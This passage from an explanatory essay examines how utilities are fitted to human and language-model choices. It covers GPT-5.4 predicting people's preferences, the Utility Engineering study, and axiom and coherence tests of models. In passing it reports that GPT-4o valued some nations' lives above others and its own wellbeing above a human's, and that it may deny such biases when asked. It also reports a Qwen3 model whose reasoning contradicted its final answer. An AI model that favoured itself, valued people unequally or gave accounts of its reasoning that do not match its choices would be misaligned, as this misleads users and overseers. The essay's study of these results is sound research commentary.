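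The agreement rates in the table follow from the correlations because each story was about equally likely to be chosen. The last two rows follow from the published regression results and compare how much income a longer life or less hardship is worth.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
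| Agreement with that person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Correlation with own answer when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Pairs in which it finds the majority's preference (estimate) | – | 86% | 92% |
| Value of a longer life, compared with people's | – | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's | – | 31% lower | 75% higher |

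The model was therefore a better guide to a stranger's choices than another person was. This is partly because people answer carelessly. People shown the same pair four weeks later chose the same life only 74 per cent of the time. Estimating how well the model predicts what most people want required removing this noise and allowing for real differences in taste. The resulting figures of 86 and 92 per cent have standard errors of about 12 points, so the true rates could be 100 per cent or not much above 65.

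The valuations are a harder test, because the model has to get the size of a trade-off right as well as its direction. When it answered at once, both of its valuations were within 50 per cent of people's, and the differences could have been due to chance. That is impressive for a system that had never seen the data, but an error of 45 per cent would still turn the Treasury's value of £70,000 for a year of healthy life into more than £100,000.

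When the model reasoned before answering, it was better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at matching their trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning focuses the model on the most striking features of a story, while trading income against years may depend more on intuition. When the model answered at once, the order of the two stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

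### What an average means when people disagree

A score fitted to many people's choices mixes how strongly each person leans with how many people lean that way. Suppose everyone in one group is undecided between life A and life B, and picks A 60 per cent of the time. In a second group, 60 per cent of people always pick A and 40 per cent always pick B. The Bradley–Terry model gives both groups the same score difference between the lives, ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Assigning everybody life A would cause mild regret in the first group, but would leave 40 per cent of the second group with a life they firmly reject.

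Asking the question again distinguishes the two groups, because people in the first would repeat their answer only 52 per cent of the time, while people in the second would always repeat it. In the life-story experiment, people agreed with themselves more often than with each other, so they did want different lives. The researchers estimate that, without the noise, an average pair of stories would split people 80 to 20. Dividing the correlation between people (0.22) by the correlation between one person's repeated answers (0.49) gives a noise-free correlation of about 0.44, so two people who never answered carelessly would still agree on only 72 per cent of pairs.

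Whether the average is useful depends on the decision. A government has to set one speed limit for everybody, so it needs a single value for a year of life, and the population average is a reasonable place to start. A careers adviser can treat each client separately, and one who relied on the majority's preference would steer one client in five away from the life they wanted. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to personalise GPT-5.4's answers by giving it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then also their attitudes to money, work and risk. Neither addition made the model meaningfully better at recovering people's preferences.

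Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much each person counts, but a pooled Bradley–Terry fit weights people by how consistently they choose, even though nobody decided that it should. Consistent choices spread the fitted scores apart and random ones pull them together, so people with firm opinions influence the scale more than people who are torn, even if both groups care equally.

### Fitting utilities to a model's own choices

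GPT-5.4 was answering on behalf of Americans, whereas Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models for their own preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and presented them in pairs to 23 models, including GPT-4o. Each model had to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, but about 9,000 well-chosen ones were enough.

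Mazeika and colleagues then tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had held back, and GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92 per cent of them correctly. The same kind of model fitted to random answers predicted 50.3 per cent, so the method doesn't produce high accuracy by itself. The fit was better for more capable language models, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences like Maurice's.

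Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries and compared each one with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. The fitting does not guarantee this agreement, because the Thurstonian scale gets its unit from the noise in choices, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities come from choices between gambles. The agreement is therefore better evidence of a single underlying scale than the absence of circular preferences, which requires only a ranking.

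The data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that language models have acquired value systems of their own, because a model that answered as a typical author of its training text would also make orderly choices. If a model picks "A" whichever option comes first, averaging over the two orders turns its answers into an even split, and the fit assigns both options equal utility. Amara's forced choices between jobs she couldn't compare would produce much the same result.

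### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X,

where N is the number of lives saved. An exchange rate is the number of lives from one country that has the same utility as one life from another. On this measure, GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. In a separate comparison of quality-adjusted life years, it put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

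The curve can turn a weak preference into a large exchange rate. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). When a is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a utility gap of 2.3. When a is 0.2, because the number of people saved has little effect on the model's choices, a gap of 0.46 is enough. With a combined spread of 1, that gap means the model picks the favoured country only 68 per cent of the time when one life is at stake on each side. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that an exchange rate of ten lives for one may not describe a choice the model would make consistently, or at all.

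The wording of the questions matters even more. Models had to choose which state of the world they preferred, for instance one in which 600 people of one religion are saved from terminal illness or one in which 500 people of another are. The questions didn't include the fact that the other group dies. When a critic reran the experiment with the released code and added this to both options, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4, although the countries stayed in the same order.

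The researchers replied that the original questions were about hearing a piece of news, so the new wording described different states of the world and should give different answers. They also reported that the rates came much closer to one for one when models reasoned before answering. Both points are fair, but they weaken the alarming interpretation. If the question was about news, the answers don't measure the worth of a life in itself. And if a few hundred words of reasoning remove most of a bias, the measured rate reflects a quick reaction to one wording. The bias would still be worth correcting, since software often uses models without giving them time to reason.

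Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct such utilities directly. They used language models to simulate an assembly of American citizens based on census profiles, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to match the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions it had not trained on. Because the citizens were simulated, the experiment tested whether training can change a model's utilities but did not establish what Americans want.

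### Testing the axioms on models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families on the four conditions that Nadia's preferences met.

| Condition | Test | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question with the options in both orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow | The choice changes, or the model calls the options incomparable |
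| Transitivity | Ask about all three pairs from a set of three options, some of them moral dilemmas | The choices form a circle |
| Continuity | Offer a certain $20 against a gamble on $30 or $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 | The model switches between the options more than once |
| Independence | Mix the same third lottery into both options | The choice reverses |

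In every family, models that reasoned before answering met the conditions more often than models that didn't. This matches another 2026 test, cited by Andrews, which found widespread violations that became less common with more reasoning.

In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain, which limits what we can conclude. The instruction gave the models a utility function, so the tests measured whether they could apply it correctly, not whether they already had one. A person given the same instruction would probably also stop making Allais's choices. The completeness test, by contrast, is too strict, because it counts Amara's honest "neither" as a failure.

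Other results from the same experiments make the models look less rational. When the researchers asked a small Qwen3 model to price everyday objects, it would pay an average of $7.89 to buy one but accept $5.17 to sell it. People usually want more to sell an object than they would pay to buy it, like Emily with her red mug. A dealer could sell the model a mug for $7.89, buy it back for $5.17, and repeat, making $2.72 each time. When the prompt told the model to act frightened, it refused almost every gamble, including very good ones, so its apparent attitude to risk depended on the role it was given.

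The reasoning text is another reason to doubt that these choices express preferences. A larger Qwen3 model had to choose between receiving $20 and $30. Its reasoning included the point that an AI cannot receive money and concluded with "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. The language models it tested mostly met the paper's versions of completeness, transitivity and continuity. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the relative chances of choosing the first two unchanged. This condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence. The Bradley–Terry model assumes it when extended to more than two options. If a language model violates it, scores fitted to choices between pairs may mispredict what the model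 picks from three or more options, and real decisions usually involve that many.

Language models' moral choices were less consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each answered 12 sets of questions that varied in the seriousness of the stakes and the order of the options. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, but the model followed such a ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets.

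### Ten minutes of happiness and an alligator

Fitting a utility function to a list of outcomes doesn't test whether the values apply to outcomes outside the list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made new outcomes by changing one feature of an old one. For example, "A human is happy for ten minutes" became the middle rung of a seven-rung ladder, which ran from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person had ever felt. The researchers made 100 such ladders and compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives.

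Suppose a model must choose between saving one alligator from death and some level of happiness. It may prefer the alligator to every level of happiness, or the reverse, but it should choose greater happiness over the alligator at least as often as it chooses lesser happiness. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a summary for general readers, shows that GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open model, broke this rule twice. It chose ordinary happiness over the alligator less often than mild happiness, and the most intense happiness less often than the next most intense level.

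The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chance of choosing the ladder never fell from one rung to the next.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
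| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

The average was 59.5 per cent. The models could order the rungs, since they picked the better of two rungs on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing them directly. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM's, and the smallest GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, and that coherence does not simply grow with a model's size.

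This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' results less than it seems to. A ladder has six steps, and a comparison fails if any step goes the wrong way. If each step went the right way 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 0.92⁶, or 61 per cent, of comparisons would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the rungs predicted models' choices well, even for models with low scores. So the fitted utilities seem to be accurate for large differences but unreliable for small ones.

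The test can also be too lenient. A model that always saves the alligator, whatever the human feels, passes because its line is flat and so never falls. Claude Opus 4.6's lines were notably flat, and its choices clearly followed the ladder in only about 60 per cent of comparisons, fewer than for any other model. Its high score may therefore partly reflect indifference to the rungs. Always choosing the alligator could be a consistent view, but it gives little evidence that a model can judge fine differences in happiness.

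GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to continue text, scored 10.1 per cent for consistency, while the version trained further as an assistant scored 79.5 per cent. This suggests that much of the consistency comes from the later training, though the researchers had to question the base model by a different method. Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89 per cent on ladders about human and animal lives but only 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. People write contradictory things about religion and freedom, and models trained on that writing may reproduce the contradictions.

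### Are preferences the wrong basis for AI?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even a perfect model of people's choices would be the wrong basis for building AI systems. They criticise a group of assumptions they call "preferentist": that a utility function describes how people choose, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

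One objection to relying on preferences is that people derive them from reasons and values, often on the spot. When a nurse picks the better of two answers to a worried patient, the record contains only "A", not whether A was kinder, more accurate or just shorter. A reward model trained on such records has to infer the reason. Preferences also change and depend on context, so it is unclear which ones a long-lived assistant should satisfy, especially if its own advice is changing them. Expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences deserve to be satisfied.

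They propose instead that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as we expect of a good librarian or doctor. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and different systems would have different ones. Fitting rewards to preferences would remain acceptable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one of their values off against another.

A defender can reply that this objection mistakes the purpose of the numbers, because choices can be evidence about a standard without being the standard. If developers ask raters "Which answer would a good nurse give?" instead of "Which do you prefer?", they still get noisy comparisons between pairs and can fit the same Bradley–Terry model. Somebody has to check whether a system meets its standard, and comparisons are one of the cheapest ways to do it, even though most people would agree that a rater's liking for an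 answer doesn't make it good advice.

Another reply is that standards leave trade-offs open. A good doctor is honest and kind, but sometimes has to choose between honesty and kindness. Written principles for AI models have the same gap, and a developer who trains a model on examples of such conflicts is setting how much each value counts against the other, even if no one writes it down. Negotiation doesn't avoid the problem of combining people's views either, because if the parties can't all agree, someone has to decide whose objection counts for more.

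Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reasonably answer part of this by arguing that settling the norms of one role is easier than ranking every outcome. People who disagree about religion, for example, can still agree on how a librarian should treat a request for a book. This argument is more convincing for a tool with one job than for a general assistant that people consult about medicine, money and their marriages. The objection succeeds against defining a good AI system as one that satisfies preferences, but it is much weaker against using preferences as one source of evidence, as long as the developers say what question the raters were answering.

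Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024, and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 per cent of the papers, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. These shares probably overstate how dominant the approach is, because the researchers searched for papers that cited four well-known ones, three of which mention human preferences or human feedback in their titles. Classifying the papers also required judgement, and pairs of readers agreed only three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values.

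Smart and colleagues also suggest that models may behave like utility maximisers because developers train them on the assumptions of utility theory. The gap between the two versions of GLM-4.5 is consistent with this explanation. If they are right, an orderly set of utilities in a language model is as much evidence of its training as of anything it developed independently.

That makes it important to know who supplied the choices. Of the papers that used human raters, 77 per cent did not state how many there were, and 91 per cent of all the papers did not specify whose values they referred to. One exception, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, describes the result as matching the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".
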